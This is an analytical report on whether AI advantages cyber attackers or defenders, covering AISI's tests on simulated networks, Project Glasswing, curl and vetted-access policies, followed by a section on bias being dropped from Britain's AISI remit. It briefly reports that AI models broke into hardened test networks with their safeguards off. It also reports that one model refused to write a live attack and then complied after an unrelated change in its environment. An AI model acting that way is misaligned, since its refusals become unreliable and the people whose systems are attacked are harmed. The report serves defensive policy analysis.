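| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When both sides search very little, attackers rarely find anything. At 50%, attackers find about five flaws, and defenders have probably missed some of those. At 99%, defenders miss almost nothing.

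The later gain for defenders depends on the supply of flaws shrinking. Programmers add new flaws with new code, and if AI leads companies to write much more code, they may add flaws as fast as defenders can remove them. Nobody knows which row of the table describes today's software, so the argument doesn't predict when the advantage would shift to defenders.

### Finding a flaw is not the same as fixing it

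The ten-flaw example also assumes that defenders remove a flaw as soon as they find it. Another calculation, also with invented numbers, includes the delay between finding a flaw and removing it.

Suppose a program has a single flaw. Attackers find it at rate *a* per year and defenders at rate *d*, and once defenders have found it, a fix takes *L* years to reach users. The chance that attackers find it first is a/(a + d). The chance that defenders find it first is d/(a + d), but attackers may still discover it while users wait for the fix, with probability 1 − e^(−aL). The chance that attackers get a usable flaw is therefore:

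a/(a + d) + d/(a + d) × (1 − e^(−aL))

| | a | d | Time to fix | Chance that attackers get a usable flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 months | 27% |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 1 | 3 | 3 months | 42% |
| Both search and fixing are ten times faster | 1 | 3 | 9 days | 27% |
| Only defenders search ten times faster | 0.1 | 3 | 3 months | 6% |

If AI speeds up both sides' searches equally but fixing takes as long as before, attackers gain. If fixing speeds up too, the chance returns to 27%, but everything happens in a tenth of the time, so attackers could exploit many more old flaws in the first year than they used to.

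The formula leaves out attacks made after a flaw is disclosed. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Slow installation is therefore more dangerous than the formula implies.

It also covers only one flaw. If a program had ten such flaws, each with a 27% chance of becoming usable, attackers would have about a 96% chance of getting at least one usable flaw. Many attackers also don't need an undiscovered flaw. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Better searches for flaws would do little to stop either of these.

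### The case for attackers

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation for American policymakers, says attackers have historically had the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders must cover them all. Zhang emphasises the same asymmetry.

The argument applies best to an attacker who will accept any victim. It is weaker once an attacker is inside a particular network, because the attacker has to complete many steps and the defenders need to notice only one. If the defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each step of a 32-step attack, like the one in AISI's test "The Last Ones", the attacker would finish unnoticed about 19% of the time. But noticing a step helps only if somebody responds before the attack is over.

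Another argument is that AI speeds up attackers' work more than defenders' work. According to the National Academies, AI can reduce the number of steps needed to find flaws and deceive employees. Defenders have to coordinate teams, check alerts and install patches without breaking anything, and this work is harder to shorten. This is probably the best argument for a short-term attacker advantage, because it describes the second row of the table, where finding flaws speeds up and fixing them doesn't. AI can write a patch in minutes, but that is little help to a factory that can stop its machines only twice a year. The factory does have other options, such as disconnecting the vulnerable machine from the internet.

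Failed attempts also cost attackers little money. In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. The median cost per run was $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, $50,000, the low end of the financial range for Zhang's example of a criminal group, would pay for nearly 300 runs. But a failed intrusion can also expose tools and access that took months to obtain, which would matter much more to a spy who wants to stay hidden for years than to an extortionist.

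*Tipping the Scales* (2025), Caleb Withers's report for the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that unreliable AI hurts defenders more than attackers, especially when the attacker doesn't mind collateral damage. Suppose a monitoring tool checks a million events a day, ten of which are malicious. If it catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms. About 99% of its alarms will then be false, whereas an attack tool that was wrong that often could still make money.

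AI can sort security alerts as well as raise them. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that AI now reviews almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person does. Few companies have OpenAI's expertise, and even OpenAI leaves the highest-impact decisions to people, so people still limit how fast it can respond where a mistake would do the most harm.

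CNAS also expects the cost of running the best models to favour attackers. Defenders may not be able to afford to use such models on everything they own, while attackers can choose one promising part. Zero Energy's results make this less worrying for small networks. A company could attack its own copy of such a network every week for less than $9,000 a year, plus the cost of paying people to fix what the model found. But a successful run finds one route in and may miss others, and a large company has far more to check.

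The same report raises the concern that if AI could run cyberattacks from start to finish, governments could much more easily time them to support an invasion. Cyberattacks played a fairly modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, partly because sophisticated operations take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. A rise in ordinary crime would give little warning that governments had gained this ability.

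### The case for defenders

Makers of closed software can read its source code, while outsiders often have only the finished program. This helps the makers find flaws first. Defenders don't have this advantage with open-source software, which anyone can read, and nor does a hospital that buys a closed program and can't see its source code. The advantage may also shrink as models get better at analysing finished programs.

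Makers can also test software before they release it. In the formula, defenders then search while the attackers' rate is zero, so a thorough search could remove many flaws before any attacker could find them. Brockman says OpenAI is starting to train models to write more secure code, and expects them to help with formal verification, which is mathematically proving that a program has certain properties.

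This argument is strong for new software. But a proof covers only the properties that someone specified, and it won't stop an employee from giving away a password. Testing before release also doesn't protect the old software that hospitals and power stations already use.

Defenders should know their own networks better than an intruder does. The National Academies consultation describes a future in which AI continuously checks a company's systems, looks for flaws, fixes them and responds to intruders, using a shared and constantly updated picture of the network. Attackers would find this hard to copy because they can't see the whole network.

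Many organisations can't see their whole network either. The NCSC now asks them whether they know which of their systems are exposed to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Even AISI's Zero Energy, which a security company helped build and whose design the NCSC helped review, had a misconfigured router that gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. A company that has been adding equipment for twenty years probably has many more such errors. AI could help find them, but only if the company gives the AI access to its systems, and somebody still has to act on the results.

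### What experts and officials expect

Most of the assessments that take a side expect attackers to gain more at first. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) used research papers and reports of real use to grade AI's effect on each stage of attack and defence, on a four-level scale from no demonstrated effect to large-scale real-world use. They found that criminals were already using AI widely to deceive people, for example through phishing and deepfakes, but that most AI attacks on software had happened only in research. Defenders were using AI to detect threats but not much to prioritise and fix flaws. The researchers concluded that AI would probably benefit attackers more in the short term, and that a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage.

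These grades depend on what people publish. A researcher can publish a paper about a new attack, but a company has little reason to announce how it stopped an intruder, so the method may understate the use of AI in defence. Guo and colleagues also cite rises of 135% in social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) and 260% in voice phishing since people began using ChatGPT, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused them.

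A later version of the paper, with Potter as first author, adds a survey of experts, who expected AI to keep favouring attackers but the gap to narrow gradually. Their forecast is informed opinion rather than a measurement, and they may have been relying on the same arguments about asymmetry and slow patching.

The National Academies consultation also predicts a period of elevated risk, followed by a possible defensive advantage if investment and coordination continue. But it says there are no widely accepted ways to measure how well AI performs at attack or defence, so its forecast rests mainly on reasoning about how each side works. The consultation contains no formal findings or recommendations, so it carries less authority than the National Academies' name might suggest.

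Other assessments are less definite. CNAS judged in September 2025 that AI had so far helped defenders on balance. It warned that this could change, but said the outcome was "not predetermined" and would vary from tool to tool. Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, considered it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Both reports predate Claude Mythos Preview and Astra, so they don't take account of the most capable recent models.

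The NCSC's warning of 1 December 2026 does take account of them. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) is a blog post by Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer. The agency's formal assessment of the threat up to 2028, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), is a separate document.

Haigh was responding to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models broke into the network in every run that finished, although AISI had not planted a route for them to find. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automated protection, but no security team watched for intruders.

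Haigh cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could "reliably compromise any hardened organization today" (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*) or show that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves. Defenders could probably detect such attacks, he said, according to KBY Technologies. His judgement therefore depends on the target, as Slayton's argument would suggest, and he does not say which side AI favours overall.

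The NCSC has also reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, but the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. This is evidence that relative cost has moved in the attackers' favour, though we can infer little from it about the success rate or total damage.

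In November, The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reported that Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, similarly blamed weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long". The NCSC's job includes persuading organisations to improve their security, which gives it a reason to emphasise danger. But its officials evidently don't think attackers are bound to win. In August, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that following established security practices was essential to maintaining "a defensive advantage in the AI era", according to an NCSC statement.

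### OpenAI's "defender's window"

OpenAI says that defenders have a temporary opportunity. Brockman says that earlier in 2026 the company began releasing its cyber abilities only to trusted defenders, and that downloadable models from other companies are only a few months behind. He wants organisations to use AI to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, describes a "limited window" and predicts that attacks will become much more widespread and sophisticated within months.

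This is compatible with the forecast of the National Academies consultation, in which attackers have the advantage now and defenders may gain it later, although the order seems reversed. OpenAI is describing who has access to the best models, while the consultation's forecast is about how quickly each side can put a model to use. Defenders could have better tools and still fall behind because they take months to install fixes.

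The earlier formula can be extended to estimate how much a head start might help defenders. Suppose AI makes both sides search ten times faster, but defenders get it first, and fixes still take three months. With no head start, attackers have a 42% chance of getting a usable flaw. A four-month head start reduces this to about 22%, and a six-month head start to about 15%. Haigh cites AISI reporting that downloadable models lag four to six months behind the best ones. He expects downloadable models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

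Those percentages assume that every defender uses the better model from the first day. In early September, OpenAI's Daybreak service for vetted defenders had users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* (2026). The NCSC notified 8,500 organisations of suspected break-ins in one year, ITPro reported. Some Daybreak users are security companies that protect many customers, so the service also helps organisations that don't use it directly, but many others will have had no head start.

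OpenAI has a commercial interest in persuading organisations to act quickly. Its $1 billion offer to utilities, local governments and other defenders with small budgets consists of credit for its own products, which it wants them to use within six months. It also titled a keynote "The Defender's Window" in *Intelligence at Work*, its series of events for businesses. And the claim supports its decision to keep developing models that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. However, Brockman tells readers to consider competitors' products too, and the NCSC, which doesn't sell AI models, also wants organisations to act urgently.

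Brockman's example shows how fast defence can be in an easy case. He asked ChatGPT to check his personal website, and in about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, many of which he thought probably weren't exploitable on their own. It then fixed them in about an hour. But he could approve any change to his site himself and had little to lose if something broke. A water company needs to be sure that a change won't interrupt the supply. If it takes a year to replace an old control system, a six-month head start will end before the work is finished.

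## Measured contests between cyber attackers and defenders

Very few studies have measured AI's effect on both cyber attack and defence. One pitted AI agents against each other on practice machines. Another tracked what happened to real software after a small group of companies got a better model than everyone else had.

### Twenty-three contests and several ways to score them

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 contests on Hack The Box, an online platform for practising hacking. In each, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had to protect their own while breaking into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent working at the same time. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, and each contest lasted 15 minutes.

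Each contest had two teams, so there were 46 results for each role. Defending agents patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of theirs, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of theirs. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would occur about 2% of the time.

But defending agents often broke the services they were meant to protect, for example by changing remote-login settings that had nothing wrong with them. The platform repeatedly checked whether each machine's services still worked. When the researchers counted only teams that patched a flaw and kept everything running, the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9%. When they also required that nobody had broken in, it fell to 15.2%. Neither rate differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

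The researchers made the test of defence stricter but kept the easiest test of attack. Their data also allow stricter tests of attack:

| Attackers | Share of 46 | Defenders | Share of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained initial access | 28.3% | Patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Captured the file that proves access to a user's account | 13.0% | Also kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Captured the file that proves full control of the machine | 2.2% | Also kept every attacker out | 15.2% |

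Defenders lead if both sides face their easiest test or if both face their hardest. Attackers lead, though not significantly, if initial access counts as a win and defenders must do everything right. The appropriate test depends on the attacker. A spy looking for a way into a network may need only initial access, while someone who wants to wreck a machine probably needs full control.

The platform's own points system gave odd results too. One team captured a file worth 100 points but lost 100 for interrupted services, so it drew with a team that had captured nothing. Balassone and colleagues attribute three of the 11 wins to captured files, but in two of them both teams had captured a file, and the team that had kept its services running better won.

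The study is framed as a challenge to the idea that AI favours attackers, but it is too small to rule that idea out. On the strictest test of defence, the 95% confidence interval runs from a defenders' lead of about 4 percentage points to an attackers' lead of about 30. The conditions also helped defenders, who started with full administrative access while attackers had only the machine's address. The 15-minute limit cut off attacks that needed several steps, and people sometimes had to redirect agents that had got stuck.

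The security company Alias Robotics built the agent software, and several of its staff worked on the study, which ends by recommending that software to defenders. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a later paper from the company, cites the contests as evidence that "agentic defenders out-patch attackers" and argues for having AI agents run product security continuously. Where it cites the contests, it doesn't mention that the defenders' lead disappeared once they had to keep services running.

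### Project Glasswing as a natural experiment

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving twelve launch partners access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own and open-source software. The partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase. IBM joined in May. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations at the launch and about 150 more in June.

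*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a preprint from Queen Mary University of London, uses the launch to estimate the effect of access to the model. Most publicly disclosed flaws receive an identifier in a shared international list, which records the date and the affected company. Other catalogues record which flaws attackers have used. With these records, a researcher can count the flaws that defenders found and those that attackers exploited.

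The study compares the 12 launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after it. Other American companies would be a less reliable comparison because some may have joined secretly in June. Chinese firms could not have joined, because Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025. Anthropic also bars Russian companies, but the nine in the data disclosed only ten flaws over those 12 months, and adding them does not change the result.

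These Chinese firms could use less capable Chinese AI models. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. The study therefore estimates what a better model adds for companies that already have AI.

Mosk uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes rather than levels. If one group's disclosures triple while the other group's rise by half, the estimated effect is a doubling (3 ÷ 1.5 = 2). This estimate is valid only if both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without the new model.

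### More disclosures and no slower fixes

The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of serious flaws rose by about 150%. The increase also covered faults such as missing permission checks, which no automatic test can confirm, so the model was finding more than the memory errors that AI finds most easily.

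The evidence suggests that the companies were publishing new findings rather than old ones they had held back. The typical gap between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws credited to the companies' own security teams rose from about 4 per company each month to 32.

Under the earlier theory, attackers may gain if AI speeds up finding flaws but not fixing them. Mosk found no slowdown in fixing in records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to software makers and notes when each fix is ready. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The organisations that package Linux for users also shipped fixes for Glasswing firms' flaws as quickly as before, typically within a day.

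These measurements leave out flaws that nobody has fixed or disclosed yet, so they can understate how long fixes take. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. A backlog could therefore be growing even though the released fixes look prompt.

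Cloudflare's security chief, Grant Bourzikas, warned that fixing flaws faster than a company can test the fixes creates worse bugs than the original ones, according to R&D World. He recommended dividing networks so that a flaw in one part doesn't give an attacker access to the rest.

### A smaller share exploited, but not fewer attacks

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in zero-day vulnerabilities, which Mosk defines as flaws that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure.

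This sounds like a large victory for defenders, but the number of exploited flaws did not change detectably. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the flaws that the Glasswing firms disclosed each month within three months of disclosure. The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers didn't use. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters:

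| | Flaws disclosed | Flaws exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 6 | 1.5% |
| After, if disclosures double | 800 | 6 | 0.75% |
| After, if exploitation halves | 400 | 3 | 0.75% |

The share of flaws exploited halves in both "after" rows, but customers face less exploitation only in the last one. Mosk calls the effect in the middle row "dilution", and his data look more like that row. Some dilution is almost automatic, because companies often learn of a zero-day by noticing an attack, while a flaw that a model finds by reading code usually has no known attack. Adding many such flaws to the list lowers the share exploited even if attackers change nothing.

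The constant number is still mildly good news. Attackers read disclosures too, so doubling disclosures could have led to many more attacks on customers who hadn't installed the fixes. Attackers apparently didn't use the additional opportunities, even though a widely used forecasting system rated the new flaws just as likely to be attacked as the old ones, and public code for exploiting the firms' flaws grew by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures.

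Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws. If so, the result depends on attackers having a shortage of labour, which AI could end.

Defenders may also have found flaws that attackers would otherwise have discovered later. Mosk calls this pre-emption but does not claim to have shown it, because pre-emption should reduce the number of zero-days and that number hasn't fallen. But a fall might take longer to appear, because most of the zero-days attackers used in the first six months after the launch had probably been developed before it.

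### How well the comparison holds up

The Glasswing firms, which Anthropic did not choose at random, are among the world's largest software makers. They have big security teams and early access to many other tools, so their disclosures might have risen anyway. Mosk looked for a similar jump a year earlier and found none, and the two groups were not clearly diverging in the months before the firms got access. These checks make a long-running trend a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out another change in the spring of 2026.

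One such change was the February release of Claude Opus 4.6, which the Chinese firms also couldn't use. When Mosk allowed for a separate shift starting that month, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 60%. The 60% figure may be too low, because the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so part of its effect would be counted in the February shift. Still, the study's claim of "more than doubled" is less secure than it appears in the summary.

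Many of the Chinese firms are also very different businesses. Two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for a large part of the group's disclosures, and the average Chinese firm published less than one flaw a month. Growth at such small firms barely registers on the mathematical scale Mosk uses for his main estimate, which could exaggerate the gap between the groups. But when he used raw counts instead, he estimated a larger increase, to about three times the earlier level. When he limited the Chinese group to 27 named technology firms, the estimated increase was about 90%.

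A comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms showed a much smaller increase, about 40%, with weaker statistical support. The comparison had to end in May, before the June expansion, and the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose most after it ended. Oracle, one of the 26 firms, went from disclosing about 28 flaws a month before the launch to more than 700 from June to September. It may have joined the programme by then or used other models, but public records don't show which.

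China's disclosure rules also complicate the comparison. Since 2021, software makers there have had to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and the rules restrict sharing details with foreign organisations. Rules that stay the same don't bias a comparison of changes, but a new restriction in April would have made the Glasswing firms look better. Mosk found no sign of one, and monthly disclosures for Chinese products rose from about 157 to 193. He accepts that no public data could reveal flaws that the authorities kept secret.

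The results on exploitation are weaker than those on disclosure because few flaws are exploited. In one comparison, the Chinese firms had eight exploited flaws and the Glasswing firms had 59. Investigators also notice attacks on Chinese products later, typically 175 days after disclosure, so a one-month or three-month window misses most of them. In the comparison with Chinese firms, the fall in the share of flaws exploited is statistically significant after one month but not after three. In the comparison with the 26 others, it is significant after three months but not after one. Mosk calls the fall "suggestive rather than established".

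His finding about the number exploited relies on the comparison with the 26 other firms, so it covers only flaws that companies disclosed in the first two months after the launch. Given the study's standard errors, the number exploited within three months could have fallen by about two thirds or risen by nearly 40%, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement or deterioration.

The study also doesn't measure whether customers installed the fixes. A company that publishes a hundred fixes improves its record even if a hospital installs none of them and is no safer. The attackers in the study lacked Mythos Preview, so the study can't show what happens when both sides have a model this capable.

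### What happened at curl

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, found the model much less impressive. Curl is an open-source data-transfer program that many other products rely on. In a May 2026 blog post, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, he reported that the model had found a single flaw. According to R&D World, it was a low-severity flaw in 178,000 lines of code, and earlier AI tools had found more. In passages of the post reproduced by bubbles.town, Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". He also said he had signed a contract for access but had waited weeks without getting it.

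Curl is a hard test because its developers had checked the code for decades and earlier AI tools had already helped remove some of the easier flaws. A company with neglected software might get very different results from the same model. Results also depend on how people use the model. Cloudflare found that a single agent searching a large program covers only a tiny fraction of it, so the company ran about fifty agents in parallel on narrow tasks and had another model try to disprove their findings. Still, Stenberg's report is evidence that a high score on hacking tests doesn't guarantee that a model will find many flaws in well-maintained code.

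On 15 September, an Anthropic employee using the company's new scanner for open-source software reported a flaw that Stenberg called one of curl's worst in a long time, according to daniel.haxx.se. It could in principle let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, though he thought a successful attack very unlikely. The curl team brought its next release forward by two weeks. If the flaw was already in the code in May, the earlier search missed it.

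By then Stenberg was complaining mainly about the number of reports. In daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he described a shift around March from worthless AI-written reports to "high quality chaos". By October the maintainers felt close to their limit. Since 26 October, they have handled reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people can help. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to use those flaws before users receive a fix.

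Mosk found no such strain, but most of the firms he studied are among the richest in the world. Curl's experience suggests that the same wave of discoveries can overwhelm a small team whose work those firms' products may depend on.

### Access limited to vetted defenders

Mosk treats Glasswing as an experiment, but Anthropic uses it as a release policy, and OpenAI has adopted a similar one with its Daybreak programme. The most permissive tier, Daybreak Red, covers authorised work such as breaking into a client's systems to test them. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in that tier and planned to extend it to the rest within weeks, CNA reported.

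OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. The company also says the model helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, including 588 previously unknown ones. It sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. These are OpenAI's own figures, although Mozilla's rating provides some outside support for the first. They show how useful such a model could be to defenders, and to attackers with the same access.

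A policy of limited access assumes that dangerous attackers can't pass the vetting, steal an approved customer's access or get a similar model elsewhere. This assumption fits a lone criminal or a small gang quite well, but it fits a state intelligence service badly, because a state might steal the model, recruit someone at an approved company or build its own. Anthropic has acknowledged a similar weakness in its biology filters.

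The developers limit who gets the model rather than releasing it widely and relying on it to refuse harmful requests. Cloudflare's tests of Mythos Preview suggest that access matters more because refusals are unreliable. The model refused to write a demonstration attack against a live system, then agreed after an unrelated change in its working environment.

But each additional organisation weakens the vetting a little. Suppose every approved organisation has a 0.1% chance each year of having its access stolen, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 1.3% with 13 organisations, 18% with 200, and 86% with 2,000, which is roughly the number Daybreak had approved by September. The 0.1% figure is invented, and many Daybreak customers have weaker models than GPT-6 Cyber, but such thefts do happen. The political hacker in Anthropic's September report used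 keys stolen from the company's customers.

A developer therefore has to weigh the harm of excluding some defenders against the risk that it might approve attackers. If it fears criminals who need only one working access key, it should approve few users and monitor them closely. If it thinks criminals will soon have similar models anyway, it should approve many more defenders while they still have an advantage.

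### Who goes without, and for how long

Anthropic's rules exclude whole countries. Mosk compares their effect to that of an export control set by a private company. The exclusion may keep the model from Chinese state hackers who would otherwise reach it through a local firm, but it also leaves flaws unfixed in Chinese products that people use elsewhere. The flaws that attackers exploit in these products are mostly in routers and cameras, which criminals link into large networks that can attack American hospitals as easily as Chinese ones.

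Independent researchers also lack access to the model. Many earn bounties by reporting flaws to software makers, and they now compete with company teams that have a better model than they do. Mosk followed about 7,200 independent researchers and found that those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch. The drop was small in absolute terms, about one flaw every two years for a typical specialist in that code, and part of it may be the continuation of an earlier decline.

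The same researchers reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese companies' code and showed no sign of giving up. Some of Glasswing's benefit may therefore have reached companies outside the programme. The study measures the flaws the researchers reported but not their pay, so it isn't known whether they earned less.

Small organisations may have the most to lose. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, has a scheme to extend access further, but R&D World points out that it consists of consulting and IT services firms such as Accenture, Deloitte and IBM. A university laboratory or a small water company would probably have to hire one of them to benefit. Small organisations receive the fixes that large software makers publish, but they still need someone to install them, and Microsoft and Google don't look for mistakes in how a small company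 has set up its own network.

Vetted defenders also lose their advantage when attackers get similar models. In May, Palo Alto Networks' technology chief, Lee Klarich, estimated that organisations had three to five months before AI-driven attacks became normal. His company sells security products, but Mosk cites a similar estimate from AISI, that the leading Chinese models lag by four to seven months. If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, attackers could have had a comparable model between August and November 2026. Mosk's data end in late October, so they mostly cover a period when the Glasswing firms had a better model than their attackers.

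## The criticism that national-security framing displaces present harms

Catastrophic misuse evaluations look for harm that an attacker intends, but AI can also hurt people when nobody means to. Suppose a city council uses a model to pick out benefit claims that look fraudulent, and the model wrongly flags three times as many claims from immigrants as from everyone else. The council wants accurate decisions, and the developer has sold it a legal product. An evaluator would have no threat actor to profile or uplift to measure, and the model could pass every biological and cyber test while making these errors.

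Critics argue that the present harms of AI get less attention when governments and companies treat AI safety mainly as a matter of national security, meaning protection from hostile people and states.

### Harms without an attacker

A developer that bases its release decisions on what an attacker could do leaves out discrimination, faulty automated decisions and surveillance by the authorities, because an adversary model describes someone who wants to cause harm. If officials take good results on biology and hacking tests to mean that a model is "safe", they may use it in hospitals, courts and welfare offices, even though the tests did not cover those uses.

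Surveillance is an especially awkward case because the state may be doing it. The NCSC, which helps assess AI's hacking abilities in Britain, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. Its staff are well qualified to judge whether a model can break into a network, but an agency that wants better tools for sorting intercepted messages is a poor judge of whether those tools are good for the people whose messages it reads. Security agencies also classify much of what they learn, so people harmed by a system may be unable to use the findings to challenge it.

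The more persuasive critics accept that biological or cyber attacks could happen, but object to institutions organising nearly all their safety work around them. Some critics do dismiss catastrophic risks. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a published reply, quotes and disputes the editorial.

Displacement could mean any of three things:

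- **Public attention:** people worry less about bias because they have been reading about bioweapons.
- **Money and staff:** a government or company spends less on bias because it is spending more on security.
- **Legal or institutional scope:** a law or a public body leaves out a harm in order to concentrate on security.

A government could drop AI bias from an institute's remit while the public remains as concerned about it as ever, so a survey showing undiminished concern wouldn't answer critics of the remit.

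### Britain drops bias from an institute's remit

The clearest evidence for this criticism is the change in scope of Britain's AISI. When it was founded as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

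The government said it wanted to make national security and protection from crime founding principles of its approach to AI. It wanted the institute's new name to reflect risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It expected a narrower focus to produce better evidence for policymakers. It also argued that a stronger institute would raise public confidence in AI, so that more people would use it and the economy would grow.

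Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on".

If they were right, the renaming changed little, but bias had also been part of the institute's public mission for more than a year without getting much attention, which is roughly the critics' complaint. The Independent reported that the remit still covered AI's wider effects on society when Kyle made the announcement.

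Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI's social effects, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. That would undermine the government's own aim of getting people to trust AI and use it more. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

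Unlike Birtwistle, who feared that AISI would neglect harms to civilians, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the American research organisation AI Now Institute, was worried that it would do its security work badly. Her statement focused on AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and did not mention bias. She welcomed the prospect that AISI might investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defence, but warned that superficial scrutiny could clear systems before they were ready.

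### Crimes that are already happening

The government can reply that security work also deals with present harms, such as fraud and child sexual abuse images. In February 2025 it gave AISI a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, and one of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make such images. Dane Sherrets, of the security company HackerOne, thought at the time that British work on abuse images was continuing, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*.

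But fraud and abuse images both involve a perpetrator. The council in the earlier example is responsible for neither, so a criminal misuse team would have no reason to look at it. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that security work ignores the present, but does not answer the complaint about harms without an attacker.

AISI has since taken on some of those harms too. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI, the NCSC and a government department would develop ways to contain incidents caused by AI agents, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported. In cases like the Hugging Face break-in, no malicious user had asked for an attack. A security institute can evidently study unintended harm when ministers think it serious enough, so ministers chose to exclude bias even though the word "security" didn't require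 it.

### Whether other regulators can do the work

Another reply is that other institutions are already responsible for dealing with discrimination. Britain has an equality regulator, a data protection regulator and courts that hear discrimination claims.

They may even be better placed than AISI, because bias depends heavily on how people use a model. One of the ten AI developer representatives interviewed for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) called bias "very contextual". An institute that tests a model before release can't know which questions a bank will ask it, but a regulator can later compare the bank's decisions about different groups of customers.

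To do that, though, a regulator needs legal power to obtain the bank's records, staff who can analyse them and enough money to investigate more than a handful of firms. It may also need facts that only the developer has, such as what data the model learned from. Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators often produce the most thorough studies of bias, but depend on developers for this information.

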